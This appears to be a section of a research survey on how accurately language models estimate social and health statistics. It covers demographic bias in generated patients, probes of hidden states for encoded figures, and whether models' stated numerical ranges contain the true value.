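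*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions and compared them with US data. The model exaggerated known demographic differences. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where some of the researchers work, it described a Black woman 81% of the time for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common among Black people and women.

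Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two models that reason in writing before they answer. The distortion was larger than in GPT-4:

| Model | Conditions (of 18) with a racial group more than 20 points off | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 31 points |

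The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier paper, whose prompts were slightly different, so the comparison is approximate. The team also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the patients. It contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no percentages. A disease can be three times as common in a group that still makes up less than a third of the patients, as in the sarcoidosis-like example at the start of this section. A model that always makes the patient Black because the disease is more prevalent among Black people will produce far too many Black patients.

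Asking a model to invent patients is a poor test of what it would estimate, for the same reason that answer probabilities are. If 60% of people with a condition are women, a model that is asked for one patient at a time and always describes the most typical case will produce only women. It might still answer 60% if asked for the share. Docking and colleagues accept that this could explain part of their result. The distortion matters to anyone who uses such patients for teaching, but it is weaker evidence about the figure a model would give.

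Telling a model to follow the real distribution does not ensure that it will. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) gave this instruction to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 when asking each for 100 patients with each of ten diseases. The racial mix differed significantly from US data for every model and every disease. A model that writes each patient in a separate reply cannot see the others, so to match the real distribution it would have to choose at random in the right proportions.

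Training text is a likely source of these associations. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, compared the links between diseases and demographic groups in collections such as The Pile with actual US prevalence, and found discrepancies. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) describes a similar comparison that also includes GPT-4's output. Writers mention a group alongside a disease when they find it worth mentioning, so the number of mentions need not match the number of patients in that group. Chen and colleagues also found that further training to improve a model's behaviour did little to remove inconsistencies between languages in how the model represents prevalence.

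Besides exaggerating real differences, models can create differences that hardly exist. Men and women each make up about half of heart failure patients, but 90% of the cases that GPT-4 generated were men, according to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*. The newer GPT-4o overrepresented men in 73% of the 15 conditions, compared with 93% for GPT-4, and overrepresented women in the rest. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models generated too many patients with high incomes and a good education.

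Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found both exaggerated and missing differences in a single test. Four inexpensive models, among them GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, filled in a depression questionnaire as people with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 24, and Keough compared the averages with those of a national health survey. Every group that he could check came out too depressed, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The differences between groups were:

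| Difference in average score | National survey | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The simulated gap between low- and high-income adults' scores is more than twice its real size, almost entirely because the scores of both groups are inflated. Low-income adults average 4.25 in the survey and 9.73 in the simulation, and high-income adults average 2.23 and 4.98. Both simulated scores are a little over twice the real ones, so the ratio between the groups is nearly correct, at 1.95 instead of 1.91. The comparison also somewhat overstates the models' error, because the low-income descriptions mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Survey respondents who had both a low income and Medicaid averaged 5.52. Using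 that figure, the real gap is 3.29 points, and the simulated gap is 1.4 times as large.

The racial differences are small, and two of them disappear, which a general tendency to exaggerate differences cannot explain. The models also disagree, which the average obscures. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini scored Black adults about 0.2 points above White adults, close to the survey's 0.33, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 scored them 0.4 and 0.6 points below. Shrinking the racial differences to correct for exaggeration would make the first two models less accurate and leave the other two with differences in the wrong direction.

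## Figures a model encodes but does not state

A model may get a figure wrong because training left no trace of it in the weights. It may also get a figure wrong that researchers call encoded, meaning that the weights contain enough to produce it in some circumstances but the question does not bring it out. More training data or a web search can supply a missing figure, while a different prompt or more reasoning might recover an encoded one. An accuracy score does not distinguish the two cases because it counts both as wrong. The answer-in-English test in *NaijaFacts* could not distinguish them either, because it changed only the language of the reply.

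### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Anything the model has learned about a county can affect the answer only through its hidden states. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not give outsiders access to hidden states, so researchers study open models, which they can run themselves.

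A linear probe is a simple regression that estimates a quantity from a hidden state:

estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the hidden state. The researcher chooses the constant b and the weights w to fit the known figures for some counties, then applies the formula to other counties. The language model does not change. With more weights than counties, an ordinary regression could fit almost any set of figures perfectly and still be useless for new counties, so researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

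### Probes compared with written answers

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study from May 2025, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill compared probes with models' written answers. The data cover 3,142 US counties, 244 EU regions, 374 UK districts, 401 German districts and 1,986 US listed firms. The main tests used four open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and the number the model wrote next was its written answer. The probe estimates the figure from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt.

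The study scores both by Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true figures. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, near 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the estimates tend to run the wrong way. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Indicator | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| US counties, population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| US counties, unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
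| US counties, personal income per head | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| US counties, mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| US counties, businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| UK districts, population | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| EU regions, unemployment rate | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| EU regions, burglaries per 100,000 people | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| German districts, government employees per 1,000 people | 0.64 | 0.11 |
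| US listed firms, total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |

For population and unemployment, the written answers were mostly about as good as the probe or better. For rarer statistics, the probe did much better. The model even tended to write higher burglary rates for regions that had recorded fewer burglaries. The gap remained in larger models. On the US data, the probe's average lead was about 0.16 for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

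In its written answers, Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For the other indicators that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, its answers clustered on a few distinct values, so they can't rank counties that received the same number. Most states had several of these values, so the model was not simply giving one value per state. The probe's estimates did not cluster, but they did not reproduce the exact figures either.

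The model's answers may cluster partly because it writes only the most probable number. If that number is 3.5% for two counties, the model will write 3.5% for both, even if it assigns more probability to higher unemployment rates in one of them. A probe could still detect the difference in the hidden states. Part of the probe's lead may therefore arise because the model's answer reduces many probabilities to one number, not because the model fails to retrieve a figure.

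Trained on only 50 known values, the probes beat the written answers on nearly all indicators in the five datasets. A regression can't learn much from 50 examples unless the hidden states already arrange places in a way relevant to the indicator, so this result is good evidence that the information comes from the model. The small training set also makes the method useful to a statistician who has figures for only a few dozen districts.

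Reasoning in writing did not produce the same improvement. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason before it answers, on 500 places or firms per indicator. QwQ did much better on the three county indicators where Qwen 2.5 had done worst, but was not consistently better overall. A probe on Qwen 2.5's hidden states beat both models' written answers on most indicators. QwQ also used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. In its reasoning about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ gave the national rate as 3–4% at one point and about 1.8% at another.

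### Whether the probe reads out a stored figure

The study is subtitled "LLMs know more than they say", and the hidden states clearly contain information that the written answers lack. But the model may not have encoded each county's mortgage figure. If a hidden state reflects that a county is poor, rural and in the South, a probe trained on true figures can learn that such counties have more overdue mortgages. It could then make a good estimate for a county whose figure never appeared in the model's training text. The probe would be combining facts about the county from the model with a link to mortgages learned from its own training data. Buckmann and colleagues themselves suggest that a model without the exact figure may still be able to estimate it from a general picture of US counties.

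They kept all the counties of each US state together, so a probe tested on Alabama had seen no Alabama county in training. It could not learn that Alabama has many overdue mortgages and apply that to the rest of the state. But it could still use what it learned from Mississippi and Georgia, because neighbouring states are often alike and earlier research had shown that probes can recover a place's location from a model's hidden states. Leaving out the entire South would be a harder test. Location is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because on seven indicators the probe also ranked counties better within most of the larger states.

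Buckmann and colleagues also tried a generic prompt that contained only the name of the place or firm. This prompt does not mention mortgages or any other indicator, so a probe that works on it is probably using general information. For firms, the generic prompt did as well as the full sentence on most indicators, but for places the full sentence did better. Naming the indicator therefore adds useful information to the hidden state for places, but the comparison does not show whether that information is the figure itself, a rough indication of whether it is high or low, or more detail about related matters such as income.

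A probe that finds where a model represents population in its hidden states should work for both US states and counties. Probes trained on state figures and applied to counties beat the models' written answers on most indicators. But the Llama probes ranked counties by population worse than chance, even though population is the figure Llama writes most accurately. The probe for Microsoft's Phi-3 did not fail in this way. The test is demanding because most counties have far fewer people than any state, but the Llama result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads out a stored population.

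In a further experiment, the team trained a small neural network without the true values of the target indicator, using true figures for other indicators and the model's own written answers for the target. The network's estimates had rank correlations on average 0.07 higher than those of the written answers. This is the study's best evidence against the objection that a probe learns the answer from its training data. But the written answers are noisy, and fitting a smooth rule to them averages out some of the errors, which could improve the estimates even if the model had encoded no figure for any particular county.

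Rank correlation also measures something different from recall. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of counties and d is the difference between a county's true rank and its estimated rank. Suppose that four counties have overdue mortgage rates of 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0%, and the estimates are 2%, 4%, 8% and 6%. Only the last two are in the wrong order, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8, although every estimate is at least three times too high. For county populations, the probe and the written answers have similar rank correlations, but only the written answers are often exactly right. A reader who wants one county's population is better off with the written answer.

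Changing a hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes would give stronger evidence that the state represents a figure. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 13B. They fitted their regressions to the figures the model stated rather than to the true values. When they shuffled the figures among the places as a check, the regressions failed. They then shifted the hidden states along the direction that the regression had found for population. The model's answer for the German town of Zittau was 40,000 without a shift, 12,000 at one extreme and 7.5 billion at the other. The experiment shows that the direction influences the figures a model states, but it did not test figures that a model encodes without stating, as may be the case with the mortgage rates in the Bank of England study.

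Populations may be difficult for probes in general. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama models represent populations less systematically than people's birth years. The paper suggests that this is because populations change, sources report them inconsistently, and writers often give only rough figures.

### Recognising an answer the model does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe that is less open to the objection about new mappings. It reads the hidden state for a question together with a proposed answer, and estimates whether that answer is correct rather than estimating an answer itself. The team trained it on questions that were not in the test, mostly ones the model could answer, so it had to learn a general sign of correctness and could not learn the test facts themselves.

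The team asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The correct answer scored higher in 3 of the 8 pairs by the model's answer probabilities and in all 8 by the probe.

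Across the three models, the probe's average score was 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities. The lead ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These results are better evidence of encoded facts than the county results. However, choosing the answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the correct answer was often not among the 1,000 attempts. All the answers were names, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe could distinguish a true rate of 1.2% from wrong answers of 1.1% and 1.3%.

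### Testing for encoded facts without a probe

Researchers cannot see the hidden states of commercial models, so they need a different test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) relies on prompts alone. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, sampling eight answers to every question.

In the test for whether a fact is encoded, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point just before the answer, then either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right. It counts as known only if the model also passes four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the answer in different words, and two reverse the question, for example by asking which band a bassist formed instead of who formed the band. These four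 questions are asked with and without thinking, which means reasoning in writing before answering.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each group. It leaves out the 1% or less that models could work out without having encoded them.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not known | Known only with thinking | Known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
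| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the strongest models, most failures therefore concern facts that the model can reproduce in their original context. The rules widen this gap between encoding and knowing because the test for encoding is easier to pass. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for about 65% of its encoded facts, and both questions in the usual direction for 82.9%. Few people ask the reverse question, such as which country has a total fertility rate of 4.8, so 82.9% is the more relevant figure for statistics. The failure rate on that measure is about half as high.

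The gap between encoding and recall was wider for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded. Repetition in training text may therefore affect how easily a model retrieves even the facts it has encoded.

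In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall without it, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If the same holds for official statistics, the fact that QwQ did not improve consistently in the Bank of England study suggests that it had not encoded many of the county figures. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and QwQ is an early reasoning model.

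The Wikipedia facts only partly resemble official statistics. Some are numbers, such as how many iPhone 11s Apple had sold by March 2022, but the published percentages pool them with names, places and dates. The model that selected the facts was also told to reject figures that change over time, such as US median household income, unless the text gives a date. Grading allowed some rounding, so "approximately 160 million" counted as correct for 159.2 million.

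The source of the facts matters more. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs are prose that developers deliberately include in training data, so one would expect models to encode a high share of the facts in them. Many official figures, by contrast, appear mainly in tables and exist in several vintages. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models already encode than from larger models and more data. That is plausible for facts in an encyclopedia, but the experiment does not show that it holds for a Nigerian fertility rate or a county's overdue mortgages.

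The method would work on such figures. A researcher could give a model the text of Nigeria's 2024 survey report up to the fertility rate and see whether the model continues with 4.8. Repeating this for each survey question in *NaijaFacts* would show how many of the wrong answers concern figures that the model has encoded. The text would have to leave out related figures, such as regional rates, from which a model could work out the national one.

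## Whether stated numerical ranges contain the truth

A model that cannot recall what share of a county's mortgages are overdue can still give a useful answer by offering a range, such as 1% to 4%, that contains the true figure. Researchers test this by asking for an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with a set probability, usually 90% or 95%. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the ranges were mostly too narrow, so they contained the true value less often than they should have. The size of this shortfall varied widely between tests, and the wording of the questions may explain some of it.

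### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many official figures have a margin of error. If a survey of 1,000 people finds that 20% smoke, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 2.5 percentage points either way. This uncertainty comes from the survey and is the same whoever quotes the figure.

The other kind is a model's doubt about what the figure is. A model may have little to go on in choosing between 15% and 30%, even if the survey itself was precise. When the two kinds are independent, their margins combine as

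total margin = √(survey margin² + model's margin²)

A survey margin of 2.5 points and a model uncertainty of 10 points combine to 10.3 points, so the survey's margin hardly matters when the model's uncertainty is fairly large.

Researchers who ask a model for a percentage and a range usually want a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability given all the information the model has. Asking for a "95% confidence interval" instead can produce a range that is far too narrow, because published reports often use that term for a survey's margin of error. The model could reply "20%, from 17.5% to 22.5%", as a survey report would, even though its 20% is a rough guess.

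Uncertainty about a population figure can also be confused with variation between individuals. The average weight of American adults may be known to within a kilogram, even though individual adults differ by tens of kilograms. The prompts for *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda and colleagues' benchmark of derived statistics, explicitly tell the model that its uncertainty should be about the population figure, not the variation across individuals.

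### Coverage, sharpness and the interval score

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value:

coverage = (number of questions with lower limit ≤ true value ≤ upper limit) / (number of questions)

If a model is well calibrated, about 95% of its 95% ranges should contain the true value. A lower share means the model is overconfident, and a higher share means it is underconfident.

A model can achieve high coverage with useless answers. A range of 0% to 100% contains every possible percentage, and Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, point out that an infinitely wide range has perfect coverage on any question. Even coverage of exactly 95% proves little, because a model could reach it by answering "0% to 100%" to 95 of 100 questions and giving an obviously wrong range for the other five.

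Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, or how narrow the ranges are. One common measure is the range's width divided by the estimate, so a range of 18% to 22% around an estimate of 20% scores 4/20, or 0.2. Narrower ranges are better only if they still contain the truth often enough.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines the two. For a range from l to u and a true value y, it is

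score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the range. The constant α is the probability with which y is meant to fall outside the range, so for a 95% range α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores for three 95% ranges for the same percentage.

| Range | True value 21% | True value 25% | True value 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
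| 18% to 22% | 4 | 124 | 724 |
| 8% to 32% | 24 | 24 | 344 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The narrow range gets the better (lower) score if the truth is 21%, but at 25% it misses by three points and scores 4 + 40 × 3 = 124. The penalty of 40 per point is chosen to reward honest ranges. Lowering the bottom of a range by one point always adds 1 to the score for the extra width, and it removes 40 if the truth lies further down. This improves the expected score only if the chance of that is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the top, so the best strategy is to leave out a 2.5% chance at each end, which gives a 95% range.

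The score, like the mean absolute error, is in the units of the question, so Qin and Andriushchenko compute it from the logarithms of the range's limits and the true value. An error by a factor of two then counts equally whether the true value is large or small.

### A test on health, personality and labour statistics

The closest test to the subject of social statistics comes from the University of Zagreb. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven models and asked for an estimate and a 95% range each time. The questions came in equal numbers from four sources:

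- personality questionnaires, with questions such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious
- the US national health examination survey of 2017–2018
- NCD-RisC, an international dataset on hypertension, diabetes, obesity and body mass index by country, sex and year
- job and salary data from the website Glassdoor

The team tested nine models that can reason in writing before they answer: three versions of GPT-5 (including GPT-5.2), three of Claude 4.5, two of Gemini 3, and DeepSeek-Reasoner. It ran them at low, medium and high reasoning effort where the provider allowed it. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which do not reason first, served as controls.

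The stated ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the top at 42.6%, GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 9.5%. The controls were about as overconfident as the reasoning models, so written reasoning did not cause the overconfidence.

Across the reasoning models, higher reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage or accuracy, though individual models differed. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the reference value and the share of questions for which the model gave no valid answer.

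| Model | No valid answer, low effort | No valid answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 10.2% | 79.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

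DeepSeek-Reasoner seems to get worse with more reasoning, but at low effort it answered only 11% of the questions, probably the easier ones, because it ran out of tokens on the rest. The same applies to Gemini 3 Pro, to a lesser degree. GPT-5.2 answered a similar share of questions at low and high effort, and its error nearly halved, with most of the drop between low and medium effort. More reasoning did help that model, even though the average over all models shows no benefit.

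Hobor and colleagues conclude that a model's capability matters more than its reasoning effort. The difference is large within the Claude family, but the evidence is less consistent across families. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, had a median error of 38.7%, about the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort and less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Errors of 80% or 90% are surprisingly large for a typical answer. The estimate was either between a tenth and a fifth of the reference value or nearly double it. Mixing up units would produce such errors, for example if a model wrote 0.2 where the scorer expected 20%. This does happen in such tests, and Renda and colleagues had to exclude Llama 3.1 8B from most of their analysis because it misread units. If some answers in the Zagreb test had this fault, they would lower coverage for a reason unrelated to the models'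 uncertainty.

The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the narrow ranges. The sample question that Hobor and colleagues print asks for "a 95% confidence interval", the term for a survey's margin of error, so the models may have given that margin rather than a range reflecting their own uncertainty.

Sampling error in the reference values could explain a smaller part of the misses. With 500 respondents, the kind of minimum the team set for a group, a share of 40% has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. A model's range could therefore contain the true population value but miss the survey's figure. But Claude Opus 4.5's median error, applied to a figure of 40%, is about 9 points, so most of the shortfall must come from the models or from how they interpret the question.

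### Health estimates that ran low

On the US health survey questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to a low prevalence when uncertain. A low guess is sensible for most diseases, which are rare, but it works badly for this survey because it also asks about common behaviors, such as having ever smoked 100 cigarettes.

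Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that always answers 50%. The models came closer to the truth than the rule did on 88.9% of the personality questions, 69.6% of the international health questions, 65.7% of the labour questions and 60.9% of the US health survey questions. They take this as a sign that models do well on familiar topics and poorly on specialised health data.

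The comparison depends heavily on the true values, though. When the true value is 10%, every answer from 0% to just under 50% beats the rule, but when it is 60%, only answers between 50% and 70% do. This alone could explain much of the contrast within the US health survey, where models beat the rule on 97.5% of questions with a true value under 20% and on 57.8% of those with a true value over 50%. It may also make the personality results look better than they are, because few people have extreme scores on a personality trait. The two medians are better evidence that the health estimates were too low.

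The bias may not extend to other health figures. Renda and colleagues used the same edition of the US health survey, but asked about both rates and averages, such as average body weight and cholesterol, and found that every model tended to overestimate.

### The web-search test

Hobor and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which models could search the web up to five times per question. The test used 25 questions from each source, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The paper's methods section lists six models, but its results and limitations refer to four: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

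Search made the estimates worse overall, bringing the models closer to the truth on only 39.8% of the questions. The median absolute error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and did not change significantly for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.2 the error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but with just 32 questions to compare, that could be chance. Results were worst on the US health survey, where search helped on a quarter of the questions.

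The paper's explanation is that search disrupts models that are already accurate and helps those with gaps, but its own figures do not fit this well. On the full set of questions, Claude Sonnet's median percentage error at low effort was 79.6%, worse than GPT-5.2's 70.6%, but search harmed Claude Sonnet and seemed to help GPT-5.2. The paper's explanation could still hold if Claude Sonnet happened to do well on the matched questions. A simpler explanation is that the web has no page with the right figure for an unusual subgroup, so a search returns the figure for some other group, year or definition, and the model uses it. If so, the result is weak evidence about searches for figures that an agency has published.

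### What a model's estimate is worth

Renda and colleagues measured the value of a model's estimate by how many people one would have to survey to do as well. They tested six models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba on the 178 derived statistics in *OPENESTIMATE*. Each model gave a probability distribution for each statistic instead of a range.

The main answer, about five people or five records, is an average over very different results. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from a few sampled records. The last two columns compare combining the model's estimate with those records against using the records alone.

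| Data | Model beats 5 records | Model beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats 5 records | Model plus 30 records beats 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (Glassdoor) | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company finance (PitchBook) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health (US survey) | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

On health statistics, o4-mini's estimates were about as accurate as estimates from 10 to 20 people's records. They beat estimates from 10 records on 59.5% of the statistics and estimates from 20 records on 47.3%. On labour statistics, they were less accurate than estimates from five records. For company finance, estimates from 30 records did no better against the model than estimates from five. A likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums, so an average from even 30 companies can be far off.

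Combining the two works like an average in which the more certain source gets more weight. For an estimate m with standard deviation s, and n records with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ, the combined estimate is

(m/s² + n × x̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

Suppose a model estimates the average weight of a group of patients at 90 kg, give or take 5 kg, and five sampled patients average 80 kg. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the combined estimate is 87.6 kg. If an overconfident model instead stated "give or take 1 kg", the combined estimate would be 89.9 kg, and the five patients would have barely changed it. How much it helps to combine the model's estimate with the sample therefore depends on whether the model's stated uncertainty is realistic.

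The gains in the table are also measured against a weak baseline, a calculation that starts with almost no prior information. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used good conventional methods as the baseline for a related task. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly features such as a home's location are related to outcomes such as its price, and combined the answers with small datasets. The models' estimates improved results on six of 18 outside problems and worsened them on four. Coverage varied from 10% to 100%. Using the data to set the weight given to the model's estimate was safer than using the model's stated uncertainty.

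The models in the study by Renda and colleagues were poorly calibrated, but much better than those in the Zagreb test. For health and labour data, the best models had more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations of their estimates. On a bell curve, that range would contain 95% of values. Hobor and colleagues used the same health survey and labour dataset with newer models, and never got above 44%.

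Part of the difference must come from the questions, since many of Renda and colleagues' statistics are averages, such as mean cholesterol, which vary less between groups than percentages do. The prompts may matter as much. Renda and colleagues told the models what kind of uncertainty they wanted and had them explain how sure they were before giving numbers. Changing the prompt, temperature or level of reasoning effort had little effect on the results, but the alternative prompt they published contains the same instruction about uncertainty. Testing both teams' prompts on one model with the same questions would show how much of the 9% to 44% is due to wording.

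### Why the ranges are too narrow

Asking for a higher level of confidence does not always produce wider ranges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* using *FermiEval*, a set of estimation problems from a US school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are whole powers of ten, so a range might run from 10¹² to 10¹⁴. On 500 test questions, the 99% ranges from three small commercial models contained the truth only about 65% of the time.

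For GPT-4o mini, coverage was 63% when the team asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues explain this with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers but works from a random slice of it each time, as if the rest did not exist. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, a range that should cover 99% covers 99% of the slice, so the real coverage is

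coverage = β × requested level

With β at 0.65, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% should give 59%, 62% and 64%, which is close to what GPT-4o mini did.

This explanation fits the results well, but so do others. If a model habitually gave a range of one or two powers of ten, whatever confidence level was requested, its ranges would also contain the truth about equally often at every level. Whole powers of ten also leave little room for fine adjustment. Qin and Andriushchenko found that three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did widen their ranges when the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but by too little.

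Some evidence suggests that models' internal uncertainty is greater than their written ranges express. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to different powers of ten as its next token. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three targets. Like the hidden states of open models, these probabilities contained information that the written answers left out.

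If the tunnel theory were right, asking the same question many times would help, because each reply would cover a different part of the range of plausible values. One could then build a wider range from the low end of the lower limits and the high end of the upper limits. This works only if the replies err in different ways, and Zou and Liu found that they mostly do not. In their test, errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models, and averaging 20 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was no more accurate than using one.

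A short calculation shows why. If n answers have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of 20 independent answers has 0.22 times the error of a single answer. With a correlation of 0.95 between answers, the ratio is 0.98. Twenty answers that agree closely can therefore contain hardly more information than one, even though they can look like strong evidence. Zou and Liu asked about relationships between variables rather than social statistics, so the correlation for a diabetes rate may be lower.

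### Whether derived statistics are unusually hard

A model's 95% ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time on hard and easy questions alike, because a model with little relevant information should give a wide range. The difficulty of the questions therefore doesn't justify the low coverage in these results. However, people rarely ask chatbots for figures like the average weight of diabetics over 40 who take medication for depression, and models might give much better ranges for ordinary figures.

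In practice, models do not adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age of death, and then asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the correct probability. For the hardest version, within one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

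The five reasoning models in that test were close to calibrated on average, with a mean stated probability of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. For the other six models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The reasoning models' result is the most favourable for models on an official statistic, but errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. The test also involves a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from differences between individual lifespans and would remain even if a model could reproduce the whole life table.

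A set of hard questions will therefore make models look more overconfident than a set of easy ones. *QuantSightBench* gives an idea of how much, using 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. When models could search an archive of earlier news, their 90% ranges contained the true value between 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2 and 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 65% to 73%, compared with 42.6% in the Zagreb test, even though it had a lower target here, 90%.

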